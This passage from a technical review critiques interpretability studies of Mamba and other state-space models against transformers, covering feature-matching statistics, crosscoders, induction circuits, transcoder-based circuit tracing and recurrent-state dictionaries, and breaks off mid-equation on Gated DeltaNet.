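aₘ is the set of tokens on which Mamba feature m is active, and aₚ is the same for Pythia feature p. Suppose the Mamba feature is active on tokens 2, 5 and 9, and the Pythia feature on tokens 2, 5, 6 and 7. They share two of the five tokens on which at least one is active, so J = 0.4. J is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have no tokens in common.

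The team scored each Mamba feature by its highest J with any Pythia feature. These scores ranged from 0.2343 to 0.4116. The team classed 12,285 features as "aligned" (above 0.35), two as "grey matter" (between 0.28 and 0.35) and one as "alien" (below 0.25).

The team set the thresholds after seeing the range of scores, and describes them as a way to divide its own data rather than as an absolute standard. The headline figure depends on these thresholds. With a threshold of 0.42, none of Mamba's features would have counted as aligned.

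A maximum of 0.41 is also surprisingly low. If two features are active equally often, a J of 0.41 means that each is active on only about 58% of the other's tokens. Yet Wang and colleagues found near-perfect matches for over a quarter of Pythia's features, and two features for the same comma should have a J close to 1. The two studies' results should differ somewhat, because J counts weak activations as much as strong ones and Nagaraj's team searched only one layer of Pythia. But if both dictionaries were sparse and the two models shared such features, at least one of the 12,288 features should probably have exceeded 0.412.

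### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose a Mamba feature is active on a share p of all tokens, a Pythia feature is active on a share q, and the two are unrelated. Both will be active on a share pq of tokens, and at least one on a share p + q − pq. The expected overlap is therefore

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

which becomes p / (2 − p) when the two shares are equal.

| Mamba feature active on | Pythia feature active on | J if unrelated |
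|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.053 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.333 |
| 52% | 52% | 0.351 |
| 58% | 58% | 0.408 |
| 35% | 100% | 0.350 |
| 41% | 100% | 0.410 |

The meaning of a score of 0.35 therefore depends on how often the features are active. For features active on 1% of tokens, it is about 70 times the chance level and would be strong evidence of a shared feature, but two unrelated features that are each active on just over half of all tokens would get the same score by chance.

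Searching for the best partner makes this worse, mainly because the chance level for a given Mamba feature rises with q, so the search favours the Pythia features that are active most often. If one Pythia feature were active on every token, its overlap with any Mamba feature would equal p, whatever either feature represented. Luck adds little. With 10 million independent tokens and features active on 1% of them, the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would still score only about 0.006.

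Nagaraj's team don't report the share of tokens on which each feature is active (its firing rate) or the average number of active features per token. They also have no null distribution, and they leave sampling random feature pairs to future work. Without these, the scores could reflect either near-universal agreement or none.

The narrow range of scores hints that features are active far too often. A ReLU feature whose input is positive as often as it is negative is active on half of all tokens, and two unrelated features like this have an expected J of 0.333. Nearly all the reported scores lie just above that value. Sparse features for things as different as commas and court cases should vary much more in how well they match. An L1 penalty too weak to make the Mamba dictionary sparse could produce such a narrow range. The Pythia dictionary would need only a few very active features, because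 many Mamba features can have the same best match. This is an inference from the scores alone. The firing rates, or just the number of different Pythia features among the best matches, would largely settle whether it is correct.

### The "junk drawer" feature

The three features below the 0.35 threshold all respond to formatting. One is strongly active on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj's team call the third, feature 4454, a "junk drawer". Its strongest examples are a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its best match in Pythia, with a J of 0.324, is most active on the line break after "5:00" in tables.

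The team suggest that Mamba packs unrelated bits of formatting into one feature because its recurrent state has a fixed size, whereas attention lets Pythia keep them separate. They present this as a hypothesis based on a single pair of features. They also suggest that the "External links" feature helps to reset the state, but they did not edit the feature to see whether Mamba then retains more or less of the preceding text.

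A simpler explanation is that the Mamba dictionary was smaller. It had 16 features per dimension of the residual stream, while Pythia's had 64, and a small dictionary has to merge things that a large one can separate. Nagaraj's team acknowledge this problem and reply that the merged items all concern formatting and boundaries, which looks more like an effect of architecture than of a general shortage of features. But a small dictionary would plausibly merge rare formatting tokens first, since doing so adds little to the total reconstruction error. The unequal sizes also affect the main result, because a larger Pythia dictionary offers more candidates for each match.

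Another problem is that the proposed mechanism concerns Mamba's fixed-size memory, while the team trained their SAE on the residual stream, which is separate. The residual stream is larger in Mamba-130m (768 numbers per token) than in Pythia-70m (512). A shortage of room in the memory might still show up in the residual stream, but one merged feature is weak evidence for it.

### The 5% figure

What Mohan and colleagues call a "sparse autoencoder" is quite different from an ordinary SAE. Their encoder maps a 768-dimensional vector from Mamba to 460 dimensions, applies a ReLU and then maps the result to 230. An ordinary SAE has more features than the model has dimensions, but this one has fewer than a third as many outputs as inputs. The researchers describe it as a low-rank projection rather than a large dictionary of features with one meaning each.

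They then applied a second method, dictionary learning, to the 230 numbers, using 512 entries, which is more than 230 but fewer than 768. This second stage cannot restore information that the first discarded. The decoder mirrors the encoder, so it also has a nonlinear layer, and an entry therefore has no fixed direction in Mamba's activations. As a result, the procedure can't show whether Mamba's vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set.

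Mohan and colleagues' comparison with a transformer takes up a few lines of an appendix. They report an activation similarity of 0.78, a functional similarity of 0.23 and an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57, and state that only 5% of features are transferable. They do not define these scores there, and none of the six evaluation metrics defined in the main text compares one model with another. The 0.57 is not the average of the other two scores, which would be 0.505. They also do not explain how they transferred features, how many they tried or what counted as success.

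Even with a clear procedure, the result would be hard to interpret because the study compares Mamba with GPT-2 Small, which differs from it in training data and tokenizer as well as architecture. A low score against GPT-2 could come from any of these differences. Pythia is also a transformer, but it shares Mamba's training data and tokenizer.

The general idea behind the scores is reasonable, since two features can be active on the same text and still have different effects on the output. This also happens between transformers. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four transformers and had a language model describe its features. Scores for how clearly a description identified a feature correlated at 0.91 to 0.93 across the models, but scores for whether the feature influenced the output as described correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. A gap between activation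 and function in Mamba would be evidence about state-space models only if it were larger than the gap between two transformers, and Mohan and colleagues do not report that baseline.

### A separate result on steering

Mohan and colleagues' main result does not depend on the 5% figure. They looked for a place in Mamba where scaling the activations would improve performance. Using a method that splits a model's weights into sparsely used parts, they chose layer 20 of 24, where the method's entropy measure peaked. Within that layer, they selected the 668 of 768 recurrent-block dimensions whose activity varied a great deal between inputs. They take these dimensions to reflect Δ, the step size that controls how strongly a token updates the state.

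The researchers then set each of these dimensions to zero in turn and measured next-token accuracy. For 435 dimensions, accuracy fell by more than 2%, and they multiplied these by 5. Another 155 made little difference, and they multiplied these by 2. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning on the benchmarks. The layer they identified was at a similar relative depth, between 83% and 88%, in three sizes of Mamba.

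This is evidence that state-space models have useful control points, but the details are puzzling. In a control on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, steering the chosen dimensions in layer 20 gave an accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 67% for random dimensions and 59% to 69% for other layers. Unsteered Mamba also scored 72.5%, so steering the chosen dimensions left accuracy unchanged, while steering the other targets lowered it. Elsewhere, Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% improvement on IFEval, which they call the largest for Mamba, and an average improvement of 23.32%, but those two figures can't be on the same scale.

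It is also unclear what the selected dimensions do. Removing the whole group from layer 20 raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78%, although removing most of its members one at a time lowered accuracy. Amplifying the dimensions also helped. The researchers chose them by variance and ablation, without using dictionary features, so the steering result is not evidence for or against SAE transfer.

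### Controls for a comparison across architectures

Neither study included the controls needed to interpret its percentage. The simplest is a shuffled comparison that preserves each feature's firing rate. For Nagaraj's data, one could shift Mamba's activity records along the text by several thousand tokens, so that they no longer line up with Pythia's, and repeat the whole search. Any remaining overlap would be due to chance. The team proposes sampling random pairs instead, but this would be less useful because it gives the average score of unrelated pairs, not the best score out of 32,768.

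Ognev and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their four transformers, shuffling features only among others that were used about equally often. It strongly supported some of their results. Each model activates 128 features for a given token, and all four had 59 of them in common, compared with about 3 after shuffling. Another measure, the effective number of models that use a feature, was 3.88 out of 4, but this is weak evidence of sharing because shuffled features scored 3.65.

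The dictionaries also need to match in size, sparsity and training data. Equal reconstruction scores do not guarantee equal quality. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) attributes this to a few extremely large activations, which put most of a transformer's variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. The paper's SAEs for the transformer Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

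In the middle of Pythia-160M, the dominant direction accounts for about 93% of the variance, so the usual score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about 15. Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. They tested only transformers. If Mamba has no such direction, or a weaker one, a Mamba dictionary and a Pythia dictionary with the same score may differ greatly in quality.

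The same effect can distort comparisons that focus on features with a large influence on the model. Delisle and Tan ranked Pythia-160M's features by how much removing each one worsened the predictions. When they changed the seed, an average of 9% of the top 50 reappeared with Top-k SAEs, compared with 96.5% with an L1 penalty. A study of "functional" features that used Top-k could therefore find almost no overlap between Mamba and Pythia, but it would also find almost none between two Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds. This is another reason to report a seed ceiling, as Wang and colleagues did.

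Like the comparison by Wang and colleagues, both studies also lack a control with random weights. Heap and colleagues built several such controls for Pythia. One was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in one of these they also replaced the token embeddings. As a lower baseline, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh noise for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. This noise version scored near chance on interpretability. The randomised versions scored about as well as the trained model at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, but the gap was wider at the smallest.

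Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained from random models: the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, because their features continued to respond to particular tokens. A comparison of Mamba and Pythia could therefore report agreement separately for high-entropy features, which a random network is less likely to produce.

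Researchers disagree somewhat about what the random-weight result means. Heap and colleagues say language may already be sparse and a random network may merely preserve this structure, in which case the SAE describes the network correctly. They note that in earlier work on chess-playing transformers, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues, who cite the result, instead ask whether SAEs beat random baselines at all. On either view, readable features in a Mamba dictionary are not enough to show that Mamba learned them.

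### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once, avoids the need to match separately trained dictionaries. Leaving out biases, it computes

f = BatchTopK( ½ (W_encᴬ xᴬ + W_encᴮ xᴮ) )

x̂ᴬ = W_decᴬ f and x̂ᴮ = W_decᴮ f

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the vectors of models A and B for the same piece of text. The crosscoder averages the output of two encoders, keeps only the largest values across a batch of tokens, and uses the resulting strengths f to reconstruct both vectors. Each feature i therefore has one strength but two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. The lengths of these directions show which model uses the feature:

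Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature that both models share might have lengths of 0.5 and 0.5, which give R = 0.5. A feature that belongs mostly to model A might have lengths of 0.9 and 0.1, which give R = 0.9.

This measure is biased towards finding shared features. A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces two errors while taking up only one active-feature slot, so training favours it over a feature that helps with one model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that an ordinary crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had no features exclusive to either model. The 500 features most skewed towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

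Their alternative, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, has the opposite weakness. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes another approach, which designates some features as shared and gives them a sparsity penalty 10–20% as large as that on the other features. The shared features absorb what the models have in common, which makes the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

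Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn against reading too much into an exclusive feature. The features reserved for Qwen included one that controls its alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, which appeared in every run. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four of the five runs. But most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. An exclusive feature also shows only that the other model has no matching direction, so that model may still represent the concept.

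Their study compared Llama with Qwen, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen. All four are transformers, so despite its title, the study did not include a state-space model. The work on mixture-of-experts models also varies a different part of the architecture from the one that distinguishes state-space models. No one appears to have published a crosscoder trained on both a transformer and a pure state-space model.

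The closest substitute is the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues. They trained it on four transformers with 1 to 2 billion parameters each, froze its features, and then attached the hybrid model Qwen3.5-2B by training only a new encoder and decoder. With the frozen features, the hybrid's new encoder and decoder explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. When they held out each of the four transformers in turn and attached it the same way, the average was 98%. The strengths of the hybrid's features had a median correlation of 0.784 with those of the transformers, the same as when they trained a dictionary on all five models together.

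This is better evidence of a common set of features than the 99.98% figure, because it comes with a transformer baseline and the hybrid does about as well. But the training procedure rewards the new encoder for working with the features that the transformers select, so some of the agreement comes from the training itself. Attaching a hybrid with random weights would show how much. Qwen3.5 also has attention in a quarter of its blocks, unlike a pure Mamba model. A crosscoder for Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M would be a cleaner experiment, and a second crosscoder trained on two seeds of Pythia would show how many exclusive features to expect when the architecture is the same.

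## Tracing circuits through Mamba

A dictionary lists the features a model represents, but it does not explain how the model computes one feature from others. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In transformers, they can now build circuits out of dictionary features. Whether this works in Mamba depends on where in the block the important steps happen, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments that used no dictionary features.

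### Induction in Mamba-130M

The standard test case is induction. If token [A] is followed by token [B], and [A] appears again later, a language model tends to predict [B]. It does so even for random tokens, so it must be using the earlier text rather than knowledge from training.

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in Mamba-130M with path patching. They ran the model on a clean sequence and on a corrupted one with a different token in place of [A] or [B]. They then repeated the clean run with one internal vector copied from the corrupted run, let the change spread only along chosen paths, and measured the drop in [B]'s logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Each result is an average over 128 random sequences, and the ranges below cover five distances between the two [A]s, from 8 to 128 tokens.

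| Vector copied from the corrupted run | Corrupted token | Change in the logit of [B] |
|---|---|---|
| State of layer 17, just before the second [A] | [B] | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| State of layer 20, same position | [B] | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Layer 17, convolution output at [B] | [B] | about 0 |
| Layer 17, convolution output one token after [B] | [B] | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Layer 17, convolution input at [B] | [B] | −9.1 to −15.2 |
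| Layer 17, convolution input at the first [A] | [A] | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The state of layer 17 carries most of the information. A drop of 8 in the logit of [B] cuts its odds against any unaffected token by a factor of about 3,000. Wang and colleagues describe layer 20 as a weaker contributor and the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but at the two longest distances layer 12's effect was about 2, larger than layer 20's.

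The other rows show that layer 17's short convolution combines [A] and [B], and that the recurrence writes the result into the state at the token after [B]. The merging seems to happen mainly in layer 17 itself. If an earlier block had already copied [A] to the position of [B], corrupting [A] would have changed the convolution's input at [B], but patching that input lowered the logit by at most 1.5.

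The recurrence needs information from both tokens at the same position because each write to its state multiplies a write vector Bₜ by an input xₜ from the same step. Suppose each channel's state has two numbers, and Bₜ is (1, 0) for "Harry" and (0, 1) for "Ron". If one channel represents "Potter" as 3 and "Weasley" as −2, the two writes are 3 · (1, 0) and −2 · (0, 1), and the state without decay is (3, −2). When "Harry" appears again, a read vector Cₜ of (1, 0) returns 3, the value for "Potter". This works only if Bₜ comes from "Harry" when xₜ comes from "Potter". The block computes both from the convolution's output at a single position, so the convolution has to combine information from the two words first.

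### Comparison with a transformer's two heads

A transformer typically uses two attention heads in different layers for induction. At [B], a previous-token head copies information about [A] into the residual stream. At the second [A], an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to [B], the token that followed the first [A], and copies it to the output.

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
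|---|---|---|
| Join [A] to [B] | Previous-token head, at [B] | Convolution in layer 17, one token after [B] |
| Keep the pair available | Stored key and value at [B] | Write to the state of layer 17 |
| Retrieve it at the second [A] | Induction head in a later layer | Read from the same state |
| Where the joined pair first appears | Residual stream, between two layers | Inside one block |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same algorithm, which is true at this level of description. They acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative and doesn't measure how similar the two circuits are. Their patches only test how the pair enters the state, so the retrieval step in the Mamba column is inferred from the architecture.

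The last row matters most for SAEs. In a transformer, an SAE trained on the residual stream between the two layers could learn a feature for "follows [A]". In Mamba, the block forms the pair after reading the residual stream and stores it before adding anything back. An SAE trained on Mamba's residual stream could therefore match Pythia's very well and still miss this step.

### The one-token delay

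The delay is odd because the convolution at [B] covers [A] and [B], so the recurrence could write the pair there. Wang and colleagues found the same delay when they tested Mamba on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads text like "Anna, Tom and Maria went to the park. Tom and Anna gave a ball to" and has to supply the missing name.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Mamba-370M, the model they used, does this correctly about 96% of the time. They identified layer 39 of 48 as a bottleneck. In one test, they blocked every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they had to restore. By patching the separate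 parts of that layer's convolution, they showed that the convolution moves each name one position forward.

The convolution nominally covers four tokens, but the researchers found that its weight for the oldest one is always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. It therefore covers only the current token and the two before it. In an induction task, the token after [B] would be the last position from which it could reach [A]. This makes the delay possible, but neither team can explain why it occurs.

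Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found evidence that names have linear directions inside the block. For each name, they averaged the recurrence's input at the token after the name over many sentences. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The first three names in a sentence were interchangeable in this way, but names in the second sentence were much less compatible with them. Since a dictionary needs concepts to have directions, the recurrence's input looks like a promising place to train one. The researchers proposed building a circuit out of SAE features but left this to future work.

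They did show that automatic circuit discovery works on Mamba. They ranked the connections between layers by estimated importance, kept the fewest that gave 85% accuracy, and pruned these further with a slower method that tests each connection directly. The final circuit reached 88% accuracy on held-out sentences. Its nodes are layers and their components, so it shows where information flows but not what the information is.

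### Associative recall and the short convolution

In pretrained models, it is hard to tell whether the convolution is essential or just convenient. For *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small, mostly two-layer models of several architectures from scratch on associative recall. In this task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then sees one of the keys again and must give its value. With 32 pairs and the widest models, the average probability of the right answer was 100% for attention and 90.3% for Mamba.

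To find out how the models did this, the researchers corrupted the key in the list, which lowered the probability to about 5% in both. They then restored the original vector at one position between the first and second layers. For attention, restoring it at the value brought the probability back to 100%, so the first layer had already joined the key to the value. For Mamba, this had almost no effect (5.4%), but restoring it at the final query brought the probability back to 90.3%, so the first layer had already completed the whole task. A one-layer Mamba was more accurate than the two-layer version (96.25% against 91.25%), while one-layer attention failed.

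Mamba learned the task when its convolution covered two, three or four tokens, but failed when the convolution covered only the current token or when the researchers removed it. In nine of the ten trained models that learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution carried the key past its value to the next key in the list. This is the same one-token delay, though these models had not been trained on natural language.

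Mamba does not always need the convolution. In a second task, Associative Treecall, a tree-like grammar links the related tokens, which can be any distance apart, so a short fixed window is less useful. A Mamba without convolutions still scored 93.4% by joining the pair in one layer and retrieving it in the next, like a transformer. The same architecture can learn either mechanism, but only the two-layer one leaves the joined pair in the residual stream. These results come from tiny models on artificial tasks, so they can't show which mechanism is more common in large language models.

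### How transcoders link features in a transformer

The circuits so far consist of layers, states and convolutions. To build one from features, researchers have to follow a feature's influence through each layer's computation. SAEs make this difficult because they describe vectors at particular points, not the computation between them. Researchers can patch an SAE feature before an MLP and see whether a feature after it changes, but the result holds only for the input tested.

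A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same kind of network as an SAE but train it to predict an MLP's output from its input x:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, and the second term is the same L1 penalty as in an SAE. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is a simple product:

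contribution = zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the strength of the earlier feature, dᵢ is its decoder direction and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder direction. Suppose dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 1, so a strength of 2 contributes 2 and a strength of 3 contributes 3. The strength depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed after training, so it describes the connection for every input.

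Attention is handled separately from the MLP. With the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, each earlier token's contribution through a head is its attention weight times a dot product with that token's vector. The attention and MLP contributions can be added together because the MLP and the attention heads each add their own term to the residual stream.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder and SAE features blind on Pythia-410M and found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and on faithfulness, measured by how little they worsened the model's predictions.

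More recent work also accounts for transcoder errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes adding an error term to each transcoder, equal to the difference between the true output and the reconstruction. The modified model then behaves exactly like the original on the prompt being analyzed, and the circuit diagram shows how much of the computation passes through the error terms. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies transcoder circuits to Gemma-3-4b-it, so the approach is no longer limited to small text models.

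### MambaCoders and the "hungry" feature

Mamba has no separate MLP for a transcoder to imitate. In the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, Ruggeri (2026) therefore trains a transcoder on the whole block. This "MambaCoder" receives the residual stream at one token and predicts what the block will add to it. Within a token, features connect through the same product as in a transformer.

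To connect different tokens, Ruggeri unrolls the recurrence. In one channel, the output at token t is a weighted sum over all tokens up to t:

yₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ xₛ, with αₜₛ = Cₜ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁) Bₛ

The weight αₜₛ plays the role of an attention weight. It is large if token s wrote strongly to the state, the tokens since have preserved the write, and token t reads from that part of the state. Ruggeri treats each channel h as a separate head and defines its contribution to a later feature j as

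contribution = αₜₛ⁽ʰ⁾ · xₛ[h] · eⱼ[h]

where xₛ[h] is the channel's input at token s and eⱼ[h] is the matching entry of the feature's encoder direction. Take a one-number state with Bₛ = 1, Cₜ = 0.5 and decays of 0.9 and 0.8 at the two tokens after s. Then αₜₛ = 0.36, and with an input of 2 and an encoder entry of 1.5 the contribution is 1.08. If the second decay were 0.1, because that token had nearly cleared the state, the contribution would be only 0.135.

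The product of decays in the post's formula starts at s instead of s + 1, which applies one decay too many. The formula also uses eⱼ as if the recurrence's channels were the dimensions of the residual stream, although the block's last projection lies between them. An exact version would first map eⱼ back through that projection.

Ruggeri tested the method on a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for children. After "I'm so", the model predicts words like "excited" and "happy". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 is strongly active on the last token. Activating this feature artificially after "I'm so" also makes "hungry" the top prediction. Ruggeri then kept the feature active while the model wrote stories from the opening "Once Upon a Time", and the stories turned to dinners, kitchens and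 baking.

The circuit tracer links the feature to channel 920 in layer 0, and from there to the embedding of "eat" near the start of the prompt. If this trace is right, layer 0 carries "eat" forward to the last token, where layer 1 turns it into a food-and-hunger feature.

### The context a per-token transcoder lacks

An MLP processes one token at a time, so a transcoder with the same input can in principle reproduce its output exactly. A Mamba block's output also depends on its recurrent state and on the preceding tokens in its convolution, and a MambaCoder receives neither. The MambaCoder therefore has to predict the same output whenever the current input is the same, even if the block's actual output differs between texts.

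No amount of training or extra features can remove this error. With squared error, the best possible prediction is the average output for each input, so the remaining error is at least the variance of the output around that average:

E‖y − MC(x)‖² ≥ E‖y − E[y | x]‖²

Suppose one number in the block's output is 1 if the text has mentioned food and 0 if it hasn't, and half of the texts with the same current input have mentioned food. The best prediction from that input alone is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

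This may matter less in later layers, because earlier blocks have already added context to the residual stream. It matters most in layer 0, because a standard Mamba's first block receives only the current word's embedding. Its MambaCoder therefore amounts to a table with one output per word. It must give the same output for "so" with or without the breakfast sentence, yet layer 0 is where the traced circuit moves "eat" to the end of the prompt. Replacing layer 0 with its MambaCoder would prevent the hunger feature from responding to breakfast. Replacing all four blocks would leave the model predicting the next word from the current word alone. A transformer would keep its attention heads after the same replacement.

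Ruggeri's tracer avoids this by using the real recurrence for links between tokens. But the MambaCoder and the recurrence then both describe the same block's output, so their contributions overlap and we can't simply add them up as in a transformer. Ruggeri acknowledges that the method cannot separate the two sources in the last mixing layer, but considers this minor because most information has moved between tokens before then. In the larger models above, however, the decisive transfers happened in layer 17 of 24 and layer 39 of 48, so the problem can affect important layers well before the last.

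This makes the reconstruction error especially important, but Ruggeri does not report it. The post also omits the dictionaries' size and sparsity, the change in the model's loss after replacement, and how many other features are readable. Adding an error term, as transformer studies do, would at least show how much of each block the MambaCoder leaves unexplained.

The steering results are good evidence that the feature's direction promotes food words, but little evidence about the traced route. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had already shown that adding a suitable vector to a Mamba model's residual stream can change the model's output without any dictionary. One could test the route by suppressing channel 920's write at "eat" and checking whether the feature becomes less active and "hungry" less likely, but Ruggeri describes no such test.

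### The convolution as a scaling factor

The tracer also simplifies the convolution and the gate. For each channel and token, Ruggeri divides the activation after the operation by the activation before it, and multiplies the traced feature by that ratio. This is reasonable for the gate, which multiplies each channel by a number, though the ratio ignores the influence of the features that set the gate. It is less suited to the convolution, which adds up values from several tokens.

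This error can be large in the induction circuit. Suppose a channel's values are 1 at [A], 2 at [B] and 0.1 at the next token, and the convolution weights them by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The convolution's output at the next token is 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.01 = 2.11. The tracer would compute a ratio of 2.11 / 0.1 = 21.1 and attribute none of the output to [A] or [B] and all of it to the next token, which supplied less than half a percent.

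Ruggeri calls this a crude approximation that holds when the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens. That may be true of the hunger circuit, where "eat" is a sensible source. But if the usual delay applied, the recurrence would write "eat" at the next word, "toasts", and the tracer would credit the write to "toasts". The assumption is false for induction and associative recall, because the recurrence can retrieve a pair only after the convolution has joined it.

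Treating the convolution exactly would not require much computation. Its weights are fixed after training, so each output can be split into contributions from the four tokens it covers. The nonlinear function that follows acts on each number separately, so the ratio of its output to its input would be an appropriate way to handle it. The circuit would have up to four times as many links at this step, but most would be small enough to prune.

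### Circuits in hybrids and larger models

Ruggeri's main motivation is hybrid models, where the most detailed circuit work analyzes whole blocks instead of features. Zeng and colleagues showed that recurrent layers determine what an attention layer looks up, and they also tested whether recurrent layers control the query or the keys. When they computed the query without the recurrent block just before the attention layer, that layer attended most to the correct entry in only about half of the prompts. When they computed the keys without that block, the layer still attended most to the correct entry in every prompt.

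They then moved this block from one model to another, fitting linear maps to connect the two models and leaving their weights unchanged. Granite4.0-1B, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2, had an accuracy of 0.01 without its own block. With the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses a different recurrence called Gated DeltaNet, its accuracy was 0.92. Replacing the block with a linear projection gave only 0.24, so the fitted maps alone can't explain the success. Transfer between the larger models was less consistent. Qwen3.5-9B, tested without its later layers, scored 0.35 with no block, 0.46 with Granite's blocks and 0.75 with its own. These results are direct evidence that two recurrent architectures can learn interchangeable computations, which correlations between features cannot establish. They don't show which features the blocks use.

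Larger models may also have several circuits for the same task. When Zeng and colleagues removed the same block from Qwen3.5-9B, the next attention layer no longer picked out the correct entry, but later layers recovered the answer and accuracy stayed at 1.00. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that a reduced Llama-3.1-8B kept 98% of its score on the MMLU knowledge test with one "aggregate" head, which collects information from earlier tokens. The SSM Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four such heads to keep 86%.

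Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, show how stopping at the first circuit can mislead a researcher. They looked for the parts of Mamba-2 that respond to boundaries such as the start of a text. They first selected heads by how specifically their step size Δₜ responded to the start, and removing these heads badly damaged the model's predictions there. Removing a second set, chosen by strongest activation, did at least as much damage, even though it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first. Changing the step size raised the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

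In the original Mamba, where each channel has its own step size, the selected channels did produce the effect. Jiang and Zhang suggest that Mamba-2's heads are harder to tell apart because all channels in a head share one step size, so a single head has to respond to several kinds of boundary. A trace to one channel in the original Mamba, like Ruggeri's to channel 920, may therefore be easier to verify than a trace to one head in the Mamba-2 layers of a hybrid such as Granite.

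## Dictionaries for the recurrent state itself

The dictionaries discussed so far describe vectors that a block reads from the residual stream or adds to it. In Mamba-130M's induction circuit, however, layer 17 joins a pair of tokens and stores the pair in its recurrent state, where a residual-stream SAE can miss it. One remedy is to train a dictionary on the state, as *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) does for Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 hybrid models, and for several other recurrent layers. Replacing a single write to the state with the dictionary's features often does less damage than deleting the write. This is a weak test, and there is little evidence so far that people can interpret the features.

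### What the residual stream leaves out

*Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes how a Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 reads its state with a query, normalises the result, multiplies it by a gate and projects it into the residual stream. The stream therefore receives only what the current query retrieves, and the rest can remain in the state for a later token. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model Young studied most closely, each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix, which holds 16,384 numbers, and one read returns 128 numbers.

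An SAE on the residual stream may detect stored information once a query has read it. It can't show how long the layer had kept that information, what else the state held, or what the layer stored but never used.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, that keep either the attention cache or the recurrent state from a context and drop the other. Without the recurrent state, the models no longer followed the language, persona and tone set by the context. With only the recurrent state, exact retrieval fell to zero. A dictionary for a hybrid's recurrent state might therefore have more features for language or persona than for particular facts.

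### One write and one read in Gated DeltaNet

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, designed a layer that stores values under keys and can overwrite them. At each token, it computes a key kₜ, a value vₜ, a query qₜ and two numbers between 0 and 1, the decay αₜ and the write strength βₜ. With keys along the rows of the state, the update and the read are

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

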